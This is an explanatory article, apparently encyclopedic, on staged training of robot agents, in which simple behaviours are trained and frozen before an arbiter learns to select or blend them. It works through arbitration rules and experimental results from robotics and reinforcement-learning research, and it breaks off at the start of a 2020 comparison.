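# Staged training of AI agents: learning simple behaviours first and their combination second

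## What does it mean to learn behaviours first and their combination second?

In staged training, an artificial agent, such as a robot controller, learns several simple behaviours before it learns to combine them. Each behaviour has its own task, such as approaching an object or keeping clear of walls. Engineers then usually freeze the trained behaviours, leaving their parameters unchanged, and train one more component, the arbiter, which controls which behaviour acts at each moment and how strongly. The main alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single network trained on the whole task.

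Roboticists worked the idea out between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, well before deep learning, and it remains in use. *Skill2Real* (2026), a recent system for robot manipulation, first builds a library of local skills, freezes it, and then learns to combine the skills into longer tasks. Its skills are written guidance and code templates, so this order of training can be used even when the parts are not neural networks. Engineers use it mostly to make learning easier, but also because an agent whose parts have known jobs may be easier for a person to follow.

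### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A wheeled robot with a gripper might have to cross a cluttered room, pick up a cup and bring it back without hitting anything. At each time step, the robot is in some state s, which covers what its sensors register, and takes an action a, which is a command to its motors. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores each step, and a person normally writes the program that computes it.

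Reinforcement learning is learning a policy by trial and error from such scores. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, treat a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r, together with the states in which an attempt may start and end. The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is the sum of the rewards still to come:

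Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

Imitation learning uses demonstrations in place of rewards. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, takes recorded pairs of states and actions, for instance from a person steering the robot, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible in those states. Both imitation and reinforcement learning can produce a simple behaviour. Robot shaping, a research programme described below, used reinforcement learning because, according to *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a single score for what the robot did is easier to supply than a correction at every step.

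### The two stages

In stage one, a designer splits the errand into n simpler tasks with rewards r₁, …, rₙ and trains a policy for each. These policies are the behaviours b₁, …, bₙ. For the cup robot, b₁ might earn reward for shortening the distance to a target, b₂ might lose reward for coming close to an obstacle, and b₃ might earn reward when the gripper closes on a cup. The designer trains each behaviour independently of the others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) follows this pattern. It gives each skill its own Markov decision process, and for each it trains a policy and a function that estimates how well an action will succeed in a given state.

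Stage two uses the full task and its reward r, perhaps one point for a delivered cup and a deduction for each collision. The arbiter g(s) takes the state s and returns weights w₁, …, wₙ for the behaviours. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, a single behaviour has control, which is called selection. If several weights are above zero, the robot combines the behaviours' outputs into one action, which is called blending. Training adjusts g to maximise the expected return on the full task, and g is the only part of the agent that changes when the behaviours are frozen.

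A short derivation shows what freezing does for the arbiter. Under selection, choosing behaviour i in state s leads to the next state s′ with probability

p′(s′ | s, i) = Σₐ bᵢ(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all the actions that behaviour i might take. This p′ is a transition function like any other, so the arbiter faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with n actions in place of the robot's whole range of motor commands. As long as the behaviours stay fixed, p′ stays fixed too. If they went on learning, the same choice in the same state would lead to different places early and late in training, and the arbiter's earlier experience would go stale. The formula also contains the main limitation of the method, since the arbiter can reach only those states to which some sequence of behaviours leads. If none of the behaviours ever backs the robot out of a corner, no amount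 of stage-two training under selection will get it out.

A behaviour that runs for more than one step also needs a rule for stopping. In the options framework, a standard formalism in reinforcement learning, an option consists of a policy, the set of states in which it may begin, and a termination function β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) adapts the termination function to manage hand-offs of control between behaviours. The framework does not prescribe an order of training. A designer may write options by hand, or train them before or together with the policy that chooses among them.

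Some systems train behaviours separately but have no learned arbiter. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* cuts recorded demonstrations into skills, then runs them in a fixed sequence taken from the same recordings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* composes its skills at test time for sequences of tasks they were not trained on. Both share the first stage of the method described here but replace the second.

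### What the order should ease, and what it asks for

Learning the behaviours first makes exploration easier. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and a robot that issues random motor commands will almost never deliver a cup, so it will almost never receive the reward it should learn from. If the robot has five possible moves and the errand takes forty steps, there are 5⁴⁰ possible sequences of moves, or roughly 10²⁸. An arbiter that picks one of three behaviours and keeps it for ten steps has 3⁴ = 81 sequences to try. Learning algorithms do not try sequences one by one, so the ratio does not predict training time, but it illustrates why choosing at random among competent behaviours finds the reward sooner than choosing random moves.

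Conflicting rewards are a separate difficulty. When the cup robot passes a chair, it earns reward for progress and loses reward for closeness in the same step. Suro, Ferber and colleagues (2021) observe in *A hierarchical representation of behaviour supporting open ended development and progressive learning* that when several such rewards are added together, their values interfere, and one cannot tell which action deserved the reward without analysing the context. If the penalty for closeness is too large, the robot learns to stand still in the middle of the floor, and if it is too small, the robot clips the chair. Suro and colleagues therefore teach each behaviour with its own feedback and train the combination afterwards. Someone must still decide in stage two how heavily to penalise a collision relative to a late cup, but the arbiter then makes that trade between behaviours that already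 work.

There is some evidence that tasks are easier to learn separately. Arora (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks*, reports results on MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks such as opening drawers and pushing objects. Ten agents trained with a standard algorithm, one per task, reached a mean success rate of 93%, while one agent trained with the same algorithm on all ten tasks reached 45%. On fifty tasks, the separate agents reached 72% and the single agent 30%. Conflicting rewards explain only part of the gap, because in MetaWorld the same numbers in the state can represent different objects in different tasks, which by itself makes learning harder for a shared network.

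Staging should also help when reward is delayed. If the agent is rewarded only at delivery, the learning algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions deserve the credit. Mahadevan and Connell, two IBM researchers who taught a robot to push boxes in 1991, pointed out that separate, simple reward functions let the designer reward the robot more often, so the algorithm has fewer actions to consider for each reward. Staging helps the arbiter less, because the arbiter's reward may still come at the end. The arbiter makes fewer decisions before that reward only if each behaviour keeps control for several steps at a time.

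The method depends on a good decomposition, which a person usually has to supply. Suro and colleagues describe a curriculum in which an instructor designs an environment, a goal and a reward for every task by hand. The instructor has to foresee which behaviours the full task will need and under what conditions. For example, a robot that learned to avoid obstacles with an empty gripper may misjudge a doorway once it carries a tray, and an arbiter that can only strengthen or weaken the avoidance behaviour has no good way to correct this. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* reduces the manual work by extracting the skills from demonstrations, but somebody must then provide demonstrations that contain them.

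Narvekar and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring the benefit of earlier training. Weak transfer counts only the time spent training on the final task, while strong transfer also counts the time spent on the preparatory tasks. An agent with ten pre-trained behaviours can therefore look very fast by the weak measure and slow by the strong one. The weak measure is fair if many later tasks will reuse the behaviours, but it overstates the benefit if only one will.

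### Three methods that resemble it

In the most familiar kind of curriculum learning, one network trains on increasingly hard tasks. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate it with Quick Chess, which introduces children to chess through a series of smaller games. The first has only pawns on a five-by-five board, the next adds a king, and so on up to the full game. They define a curriculum as a directed graph without cycles, where each node is a set of training experience and an arrow from one node to another means that the learner should train on the first before the second. All paths end at a single final node. The curriculum is called task-level if each node holds experience from one task, and single-task if all the experience comes from the target task and only its order has to be chosen.

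Staged training fits the task-level definition. Its graph has n nodes side by side, one for each behaviour, and each has an arrow to the full task. The trained behaviours themselves pass along these arrows, so the final agent still contains b₁, …, bₙ as they were when their own training ended, and a person can take one out, test it or use it elsewhere. By contrast, a single network trained on simpler games before chess carries its parameters from game to game and overwrites them, so it ends up with no separate pawn player. Layered learning, in which each trained layer's output becomes the next layer's input, is related to both.

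The reward curriculum of Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, is easier still to mistake for staged training, because it has two stages and its title contains the word "behavior". The word has another meaning there. It refers to secondary wishes about how the robot moves, such as smoothness or low energy use, and the reward combines these with the task proper:

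r_w = (1 − w) · r_base + w · r_aux

In the first phase w is 0, and the policy learns only the task. When a test indicates that it has learned enough, for instance because its task reward has levelled off, w rises to a target value and the same policy continues training on the full reward. The training program stores both reward terms with every recorded step, so it can recompute the rewards for old experience and reuse that experience in the second phase.

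Freitag and colleagues compared this with training on the full reward from the start. The curriculum raised the average success rate from 52.4% to 65.8% in a mobile-robot environment and, with w at 0.25, from 62.1% to 97.6% on four manipulation tasks. Higher values of w lowered the curriculum version's success rate too, although it stayed ahead. These are averages over only three random seeds, but the gap on the manipulation tasks is large. The agent has one network, no arbiter and no frozen parts, so some of the relief from conflicting rewards comes from the order in which the learner meets them. An experiment that credits this relief to separate modules has to rule out the effect of order.

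Hierarchical reinforcement learning that trains all levels together has the parts of a staged agent but not the stages. Arora ran his system both with and without stages. It contains several policies and a gate, a small network that turns a written description of the task into weights for the policies' outputs. In the end-to-end form, one training signal updates the gate and the policies at once. In the staged form, Arora took expert policies obtained independently, froze them, and trained only the gate, which then combined them for new task descriptions and unseen combinations of tasks. The two agents have the same structure, but each policy in the staged form has a task that a person chose and can name, whereas end-to-end training divides the work in whatever way raises the reward.

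### From wired layers to learned coordination

Engineers built robot behaviours in stages before they trained robots that way. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) addresses a problem much like that of the cup robot, in which a machine may be trying to reach a point ahead of it while avoiding nearby obstacles, and the relative importance of its goals changes with the situation. Engineers at the time usually built controllers as a sequence of sensing, mapping, planning and motor control, and the robot could do nothing until every part was built. Brooks instead divided the controller by behaviour. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and further levels build maps and make plans.

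Brooks's team built level 0 first, debugged it thoroughly and never altered it again. The next layer could inspect the data inside level 0 and inject data of its own, which suppressed the normal flow. Brooks named this the subsumption architecture. If a higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the lower ones carry on and the robot still does something sensible. The architecture already combined finished, frozen behaviours through higher layers, but the team wrote every layer and wired every suppression by hand.

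*Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990) describes an algorithm that learns how to combine behaviours without a central arbiter. Each behaviour tracks whether its activity correlates with positive feedback, and under which conditions it most reliably brings positive feedback and avoids negative feedback. A six-legged robot used this method to learn to coordinate its legs to walk forward.

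Mahadevan and Connell did the reverse. Their robot learned the behaviours, and the designers fixed the arbitration. The robot, OBELIX, had five possible moves and 18 bits of sensor information, or about a quarter of a million possible states. It had to find boxes, push them, and free itself when stuck. Each behaviour had its own reward. The pushing behaviour, for example, gained 1 point for moving forward in contact with a box and lost 3 for losing the box. The designers also specified when each behaviour applied and gave getting unstuck the highest priority, followed by pushing and then finding. A behaviour stayed eligible for five steps after its condition had lapsed. Otherwise, the pushing module would have lost control as soon as it lost the box and could never have learned to recover. An option's termination function does something similar. The robot learned all three behaviours in the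 same run, each while that behaviour was in control, so the training was modular but not staged in time.

In a run of 2,000 steps, OBELIX spent 72 pushing a box, compared with 35 for a single module that learned the whole task. With a second method of generalising between similar sensor readings, the counts were 65 and 27. The journal version, *Automatic programming of behavior based robots using reinforcement learning* (1992), added data from a simulator and credited the gain to replacing one complex task with a set of simpler ones. The comparison does not quite isolate that cause, because the two learners also differed in how much help they had. The single module received a reward only while it was actually pushing, and it had no conditions or priorities from the designers. Mahadevan and Connell conceded that even the better counts were low, which they attributed partly to the difficulty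 of detecting boxes by sonar.

In *Robot shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used reinforcement learning to teach simulated and real robots both the basic behaviours and their coordination. "Shaping" is the psychologist B. F. Skinner's term for training animals through successive rewards. The learner was a classifier system, a collection of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Rewards strengthen the rules that led to them, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones.

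Shalizi's *Crawling Towards the Light*, a 1999 review of Dorigo and Colombetti's book, illustrates the training order with a robot that should chase lights but run for shelter when it hears a loud noise. One module learns to follow lights and another learns to hide. When both are good enough, the trainer switches off their learning, and a coordinator then learns which of them should have control. The light-following module can ignore noises and the hiding module can ignore lights, so each has far fewer possible rules to search. According to Shalizi, this makes learning faster even counting the time spent training the coordinator.

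The advantage depended on the controller's architecture. Dorigo and Colombetti compared monolithic, flat and hierarchical architectures under different training strategies, and got the best results when both the architecture and the training matched the structure of the target behaviour. Separate training suited controllers made of several specialised modules, while a monolithic controller did better when it was taught the whole pattern at once. Shalizi notes that the book offers no quantitative explanation of why some training regimes work better than others. He also reports that the trainer's hardest task was often setting the coordinator's rewards, because scores for local decisions had to produce the right overall behaviour. Dorigo and Colombetti nonetheless advised splitting behaviours as finely as possible, mainly for efficiency but also so that the robot's creator could at least partly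 understand the result.

Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) found a further limit in tasks with a fixed order of steps. They distinguish pseudosequences, in which current sensor readings are enough to select each action, from proper sequences, in which the choice also depends on some internal state. A purely reactive agent can learn only pseudosequences. The cup robot can tell from its gripper when to turn back, but if it had to visit two identical tables in order, it could not tell from its current sensor readings which one it had already visited. The s in g(s) would then have to include some memory.

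Researchers have disagreed about whether the coordinator should also receive sensor data. In the original robot-shaping hierarchies, only the basic behaviours received it, and the coordinators worked from the behaviours' requests for action. Shalizi considers this a simplification, since the coordinator only has to learn that hiding takes precedence over chasing. Suro and colleagues see a defect, because the behaviours may not register everything the coordinator needs to know. In a robot that chases, feeds and escapes, the choice between fleeing now and feeding a little longer should depend on how hungry the robot is and how far away the predator is, but the escape behaviour can work without registering either. Later designs therefore gave the coordinator its own access to the sensors. The robot-shaping behaviours also issued their requests as binary strings, which allowed a coordinator to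 alternate between behaviours but not to average them. Suro and colleagues used real numbers instead, so that one mechanism could both select and blend behaviours.

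## How does an arbiter combine behaviours that are already trained?

A fixed rule combines the arbiter's weights and the behaviours' proposed actions into one motor command. Selection passes on one behaviour's action unchanged. Weighted averaging mixes the proposed commands, and multiplication combines the probability distributions they are drawn from. Value-based arbitration uses a different input, the behaviours' own estimates of future reward.

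### Selecting one behaviour at a time

Under selection, the arbiter is a policy over behaviours, μ(i | s), which gives the probability of choosing behaviour i in state s. If it chooses afresh at every step, the agent as a whole follows the policy

π(a | s) = Σᵢ μ(i | s) bᵢ(a | s)

An arbiter can combine trained behaviours by taking a weighted sum of their action distributions, which Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, call the additive model. To produce an action, the agent draws one behaviour according to the weights and then draws an action from that behaviour alone, so the actions themselves are not blended. A robot that gives probability 0.5 to turning left and 0.5 to turning right will turn left on about half the steps and right on the others, and will never drive straight ahead.

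A choice can also last for several steps. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) describes the call-and-return model, in which the chosen behaviour runs until its termination function ends it, and the arbiter chooses again only after that. If the probability β of stopping is the same at every step, a choice lasts 1/β steps on average, or ten steps when β = 0.1.

Since behaviours run for different lengths of time, the arbiter has to learn from choices of unequal length. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. Suppose behaviour i starts in state s and stops k steps later in state s′. The arbiter's estimate of the value of that choice, Q(s, i), then moves towards the target

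y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ maxⱼ Q(s′, j)

The agent collects the rewards r₁ to rₖ while the behaviour runs, and the last term is the value of the arbiter's best next choice. With γ = 0.99 and a behaviour that takes 20 steps, γᵏ is about 0.82, so a slow behaviour has to lead to a more valuable state than a fast one to get the same estimate.

An agent can also learn its termination functions. The option-critic method, named after *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), trains the behaviours and their termination functions at the same time. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains how termination is trained using the difference Q(s, i) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected value of making a new choice in state s. Training lowers β(s) when the current behaviour is worth more than a new choice, so the behaviour keeps control for longer, and raises β(s) when it is worth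 less, so it hands over sooner. The option-critic method is not staged, because the behaviours change throughout, but its termination rule needs only the value estimates and could also be used with frozen behaviours.

Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016), in *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, built an early deep-learning system of this kind for a video game in which players move around and handle blocks. They first trained separate networks to navigate around obstacles, pick up a block, break a door and place a block. Each network succeeded at its own task about 95% of the time or more. The arbiter was another network, which received the last four game frames as 84 × 84 pixel images and estimated a value for each of the four skills and each of six primitive actions, such as moving forward or rotating by 30 degrees. A primitive action took one step, while a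 skill ran until it terminated and then returned control. The arbiter learned from the target above, using a memory that stored where each skill began, the discounted reward it collected and where it ended.

The primitive actions let the arbiter reach states that none of its frozen behaviours lead to. Tessler and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that planning with both skills and primitive actions can still converge to the best possible policy, whereas planning with imperfect skills alone may not. But the primitive actions also give the arbiter ten options to explore instead of four.

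The main test had three rooms. The agent had to find its way out of the first, collect a block and break a door in the second, and place the block in the third. It received a reward only after completing every step. The average success rate over five runs was 85%. It rose to 91% when the arbiter used Double DQN, a learning algorithm that corrects for over-optimistic value estimates, and to 94% when the team also distilled the four skills into a single network. The last two figures each have a standard deviation of four points, so the difference between them means little. A Double DQN agent without the skills did not solve the task. It could solve it with additional rewards, but only after much longer training, and Tessler and colleagues left that result out.

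The agent began to rely more on its skills at around epoch 50 (an epoch was one block of training between evaluations), and its reward rose at the same time. After epoch 93 it used them less, and by the end they made up only about 20% of its choices. Tessler and colleagues had trained the skills in single rooms that differed slightly from the final ones, and they concluded that the arbiter was using primitive actions to correct the skills' errors. In this case the skills were more useful for finding the reward than for carrying out the finished policy.

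A simpler two-room test measures how much the skill and the arbiter each contribute. A network trained on the two rooms from scratch succeeded in 50% of attempts. One navigation skill, trained in a different room and used without further training, succeeded in about 68%, and an arbiter that could combine this skill with primitive movements reached 76%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the skill alone.

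### Averaging the motor commands

MIND (Modular Influence Network Design), the architecture of Suro and colleagues, combines behaviours using weighted averages. The behaviours are the modules at the bottom of a hierarchy, and they output motor commands between 0 and 1. Each module higher up is an arbiter that outputs an influence, a number between 0 and 1, for each module below it. The top module receives a constant influence of 1.

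Each module adds up the influences it receives and multiplies its own outputs by the total before passing them on, so weights multiply on the way down. If the top arbiter gives 0.5 to a second arbiter, and that one gives 0.4 to obstacle avoidance, avoidance receives 0.2. A behaviour can also serve several arbiters at once. In the collecting robot that Suro and colleagues trained, the same avoidance behaviour served the arbiter for reaching an object and the arbiter for bringing it back. Each motor then computes a normalised weighted sum:

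M = Σᵢ Iᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ Iᵢ

Here cᵢ is the command from behaviour i and Iᵢ is the total influence that behaviour receives.

Suro and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simulated two-wheeled robot that must get around an obstacle to reach an object. In this demonstration, the bottom of the hierarchy has four constant behaviours: forward, backward, turn left and turn right. A command of 1 drives a wheel forward at full speed, 0 drives it backward at full speed, and 0.5 stops it.

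While the obstacle is still some way off, all the influence goes to the module that seeks the object, and this module sends 0.11 to the forward behaviour and nothing to the others. Both wheels nonetheless run at full speed, because 0.11 × 1 / 0.11 = 1. When the robot comes too close, the influence moves to the avoidance module, which sends 1.0 to forward and 1.0 to turn left. Both behaviours command the right wheel to go full forward, so their average is full forward. On the left wheel, forward asks for 1.0 and turn left asks for 0.0, which gives

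(1.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.0) / (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.5

The left wheel stops, the right wheel keeps driving, and the robot pivots sharply to the left, away from the obstacle.

As the robot draws clear, the object-seeking module regains a little influence, 0.16, and passes it to the turn-right behaviour, which drives the right wheel backward. The forward behaviour still has far more influence. If that were 1.0, for example, the right wheel would receive 1.0 / 1.16 ≈ 0.86 while the left wheel stayed at 1, and the robot would curve gently to the right. Once the robot has picked up the object, the top arbiter sends all its influence to the branch that returns to the drop zone. The object-seeking branch still produces outputs, but multiplication by zero cancels them.

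The division also means that only relative influence matters. A behaviour that acts alone runs at full strength whether its influence is 0.11 or 1, so the arbiter cannot slow the robot down by lowering that influence. It has to mix in a behaviour that commands slower or opposite motion.

Suro and colleagues trained the modules with a genetic algorithm, in which each candidate is a list of the weights in a module's neural network. The algorithm runs the robot in simulation with each candidate, scores the run, and recombines and mutates the better candidates to produce the next generation. This works well with delayed reward because it needs only a score at the end, but every candidate requires a full simulated run. The lower modules stay fixed while a higher one trains. The top network was so small that it learned its part in fewer than ten generations.

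Small errors in the arbiters' outputs may accumulate in deep hierarchies. A network that should output 1 for one behaviour and 0 for another may output 0.99 and 0.01. This makes no visible difference at one level, but if every arbiter in a chain of four gave 5% of its influence to the wrong modules, the intended behaviour would keep only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of its influence. Suro and colleagues saw no sign of such accumulation in their own shallow hierarchies. If it did appear, they would train the networks more precisely or filter out very small influences.

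### Multiplying the behaviours' probabilities

Averaging treats each proposal as a single number. Many policies produce more than that. For each motor they output a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μᵢ for the preferred command and a standard deviation σᵢ for how far the action may stray from it. The multiplicative compositional policies of Peng and colleagues use both:

π(a | s) = (1/Z) ∏ᵢ bᵢ(a | s)^wᵢ

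The constant Z rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. A behaviour with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect. An action is likely under the product only if no behaviour with a substantial weight gives it a very low probability, whereas in the additive model it is likely if just one such behaviour gives it a high probability.

With Gaussians, the product has a simple form. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of each factor is −wᵢ(a − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ². Multiplying the factors means adding these logarithms, and a sum of quadratics is another quadratic, so the combined policy is again Gaussian. Its mean and variance are

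μ = Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ²)μᵢ / Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ²)

σ² = 1 / Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ²)

The combined mean is still a weighted average of the behaviours' means, but each weight is wᵢ/σᵢ². The arbiter sets wᵢ and the behaviour sets σᵢ, so halving a behaviour's standard deviation has the same effect on the mean as quadrupling its wᵢ. When all the standard deviations are equal, they cancel, leaving an average weighted by wᵢ alone. Each behaviour also has a separate σ for every motor. A walking behaviour can therefore have a small σ for the knees and a large σ for the arms, which leaves the arms to a behaviour that carries a box.

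Peng and colleagues trained eight behaviours together with an arbiter by having simulated characters imitate recorded walking and turning motions. The arbiter received the goal, which was the character's target pose for the next two steps, while the behaviours received only the current state of the body. If the behaviours had also received the goal, one of them could have learned to do everything. The team then froze the behaviours, discarded the arbiter and trained a new one by reinforcement learning for each new task. Although the method is staged, the behaviours specialised during joint training without being assigned separate tasks. When the humanoid walked, for example, one behaviour was most active while the left leg supported the body and another while the right leg did.

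The new tasks included carrying a box to a table and dribbling a football to a target. Peng and colleagues scored each agent from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs. The fairest comparison is with a system that had a similar number of behaviours but activated only one at a time (selection). On the simple task of walking in a given direction, a two-legged character scored 0.98 with multiplication and 0.92 with selection. On the carrying task, the scores were 0.58 and 0.01. With a simulated *Tyrannosaurus* with 55 degrees of freedom (independent ways for its body to move), multiplication scored 0.78 at dribbling and no other method exceeded 0.12.

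These results are good evidence that selection is too restrictive for a body that must balance, walk and handle an object at once. They do not show that multiplying is better than averaging, because Peng and colleagues did not test a plain weighted average of the means. In one test, blending frozen behaviours also did worse than training an ordinary policy from scratch. The behaviours were trained to make a four-legged "ant" run in three-quarters of all directions, and a new arbiter then had to combine them to make it run in the remaining quarter. The arbiter scored 0.81, while the policy trained from scratch scored 0.95.

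The size of the arbiter's output also affects learning. Four behaviours worked about as well as eight, but learning slowed as the number grew further. With 32 behaviours, the arbiter had to set 32 weights, more than the 28 action dimensions it would have set by controlling the humanoid's joints directly.

### Choosing by the behaviours' own value estimates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a value network alongside the policy to estimate the policy's expected return from the current state. The agent could discard this network after training, but an arbiter can use it to estimate which behaviour is likely to earn a high return. The simplest rule would give control to the behaviour with the highest estimate.

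Borkenhagen (2024), in *Modular Arbitration Framework for Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a master's thesis from Tallinn University of Technology, reviews several more elaborate versions. One, from 2003, adds up what every behaviour expects from each possible action and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Summing the behaviours' estimates only makes sense if their rewards are on compatible scales. The sum also leaves out how the subtasks interact, because each behaviour learned its own task in isolation.

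Borkenhagen tried to avoid a fixed formula by training an arbiter to interpret the estimates. His robot had to find a red cube in an unknown room. One module detected and approached the cube, and another explored the room while avoiding obstacles. He trained each separately with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then froze both. At every step the arbiter selected one module, whose speed and steering commands went to the robot unchanged. The arbiter earned reward for exploring, approaching the cube and reaching it, and lost reward for collisions and for switching between modules.

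The arbiter received no sensor data. Its inputs were the outputs of the two modules' networks over the last three steps, along with its own last five selections. Besides the value estimates, Borkenhagen used two kinds of cross-check. The first asked how module i's value estimate would change if the robot took module j's action instead:

Vᵢ(s, aⱼ) − Vᵢ(s, aᵢ)

The second was log πᵢ(aⱼ | s), a measure of how likely module i would have been to take module j's action. If the exploration module gives the cube module's proposed steering command a very low probability, there may be an obstacle in the way.

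He trained three arbiters. The first used the values and their cross-checks, the second added the lowest log-probability for each module, and the third used all the log-probabilities and the ratio between the two policies.

| Test in simulation | Values and value cross-checks | With lowest log-probabilities | With all policy inputs | Suitable module alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube only: reached the cube | 13.8% | 30.4% | 78.8% | 98.6% |
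| Obstacles only: no collision | 70.1% | 75.2% | 27.9% | 69.4% |
| Cube and obstacles: found the cube | 28.5% | 30.4% | 67.9% | not tested |
| Cube and obstacles: no collision | 58.2% | 30.3% | 92.9% | not tested |

None of the three arbiters did well in every room. The first two gave the exploration module control more than 90% of the time in both single-task rooms. That suited the room with only obstacles, but in the room with the cube the robot often followed the walls until time ran out. The third switched more freely and did best on the combined task. Borkenhagen attributes its poor result among obstacles to using the cube module too much, but it used that module even more in the combined room (37% of the time, compared with 26%) and seldom collided there. The average reward of all three arbiters showed no real progress during training, so some of the differences in the table may reflect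 poor training rather than how useful the inputs would be to a better-trained arbiter.

Borkenhagen's main explanation for the failures is that the range of the value estimates changed from one room to another. The exploration module's estimates ran from −2.4 to 1.17 in the cube room and from −0.76 to 1.02 in the combined room. He rescaled the estimates to lie between 0 and 1 before passing them to the arbiter, but the result depends on which minimum and maximum he used. An estimate of 0 becomes 0.67 with the cube room's bounds and 0.43 with the combined room's. The arbiter can also receive the same number when the prospects of reward differ.

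The shift was larger on a real robot, where the cube module's estimates ranged from 0.37 to 1.27. In simulation they had reached 5.99. With the old bounds, the arbiter would have received even the highest estimate as about 0.21. Borkenhagen adjusted the bounds by hand. This is possible in one known room, but not for a robot that moves between rooms and gets no signal when its bounds are out of date.

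Even with new bounds, the combined robot did worse than its modules did alone. In a room without obstacles, it reached the cube in five of ten runs, while the cube module alone reached it in 18 of twenty. Among obstacles, it drove for an average of 23 seconds before a collision, compared with 62 seconds for the exploration module alone. With both a cube and obstacles in the room, it found the cube in only two of ten runs. The value ranges were part of the problem here, but the cube module's image detector also mistook parts of the obstacles for the cube, and the arbiter had no sensor data of its own to catch the error. Borkenhagen recommends giving future arbiters direct observations of the environment, but he did not test that design or any other rule, so the thesis does not show which alternative would have worked.

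### The same obstacle under each rule

Suppose a robot drives at constant speed and steers with a command between −1 (hard left) and +1 (hard right). An obstacle is ahead and slightly to the right, and the goal is beyond it on the same side. The goal-seeking behaviour outputs +0.8 and the avoidance behaviour outputs −0.8.

Averaging with equal weights gives 0, and the robot drives straight into the obstacle. The two behaviours turn in opposite directions, so their average is a command that neither produced. In MIND's example, averaging worked because both behaviours agreed on the right wheel. If this robot had MIND's two wheels, an equal mix of turn left and turn right would set both to 0.5, and it would stop in front of the obstacle. A trained arbiter can also learn to use unequal weights. With 0.1 on seeking and 0.9 on avoidance, the steering command is −0.64, so averaging is safe here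 if the arbiter can detect the obstacle and has been trained on enough similar cases to shift almost all the weight to avoidance.

If the arbiter selects avoidance, the robot steers −0.8 and clears the obstacle. Selection can still fail if the arbiter switches too often or too late. If it switches at every step, the steering alternates between +0.8 and −0.8, and the robot travels roughly straight ahead, as it would under averaging, because it cannot change direction that quickly. If the arbiter holds its choice for too long, the robot keeps turning left after it has passed the obstacle and loses the goal. Selection is also unsuitable when the robot has to do two things at once, as Peng and colleagues' carrying results show.

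The product rule needs the standard deviations as well. Suppose they are 0.8 for seeking, which can reach the goal by many routes, and 0.2 for avoidance, which has little room for error. With equal weights of 1, the precisions 1/σ² are 1.5625 and 25, and the mean is

(1.5625 × 0.8 − 25 × 0.8) / (1.5625 + 25) ≈ −0.71

The robot turns left almost as sharply as avoidance alone would make it turn, without any help from the arbiter. To bring the mean back to 0, the arbiter would have to give seeking sixteen times the weight of avoidance. But the rule depends on the standard deviations showing how well founded each proposal is. If both behaviours had a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean would again be 0 and the combined standard deviation would fall to 0.14, so the robot would head for the obstacle with less variation than either behaviour had. Training does not guarantee that a narrow distribution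 means that the proposal is well founded, particularly in unfamiliar surroundings. Borkenhagen concluded that the outputs of his policy networks were a poor guide to how certain an action was.

Adding the behaviours' value estimates can avoid the bad compromise, because each behaviour rates every action and not only the one it prefers. The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate the calculation:

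| Steering command | Value to seeking | Value to avoidance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The command −0.8 has the highest sum, and driving straight ahead has by far the lowest. Now suppose the designer of the seeking behaviour had multiplied its reward by ten. Its values would be 20, 10 and 0, its own best action would still be +0.8, and training would have produced the same policy. But the sums would be 18, 5 and 1, so the robot would turn right and clip the obstacle.

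## Does staged training beat end-to-end training?

Staged agents often learn a task from less experience than end-to-end agents, but they do not consistently perform better once both are fully trained. In most comparisons, the staged agent also had help that the end-to-end agent lacked, such as a hand-written plan or a separate reward for each part of the task. This was true of the best-known result in favour of staging, from 2020.

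### Picking up a block in 8,000 episodes

Pore and Aragon-Camarasa (2020), in *On Simple Reactive Neural Networks for Behaviour-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and take it to a target position. They split the task into three behaviours: approaching the block, grasping it and retracting to the target. They trained each behaviour by imitation. At every step, training reduced the squared difference between the movement the network proposed and the correct movement, taken from a hand-engineered solution.

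The behaviours received 28 numbers describing the state of the block and the gripper. Two layers of 128 neurons extracted features from these numbers, and a separate output layer for each behaviour turned the features into a movement. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa tried four ways of training these parts and compared them with a single network that imitated the whole task:

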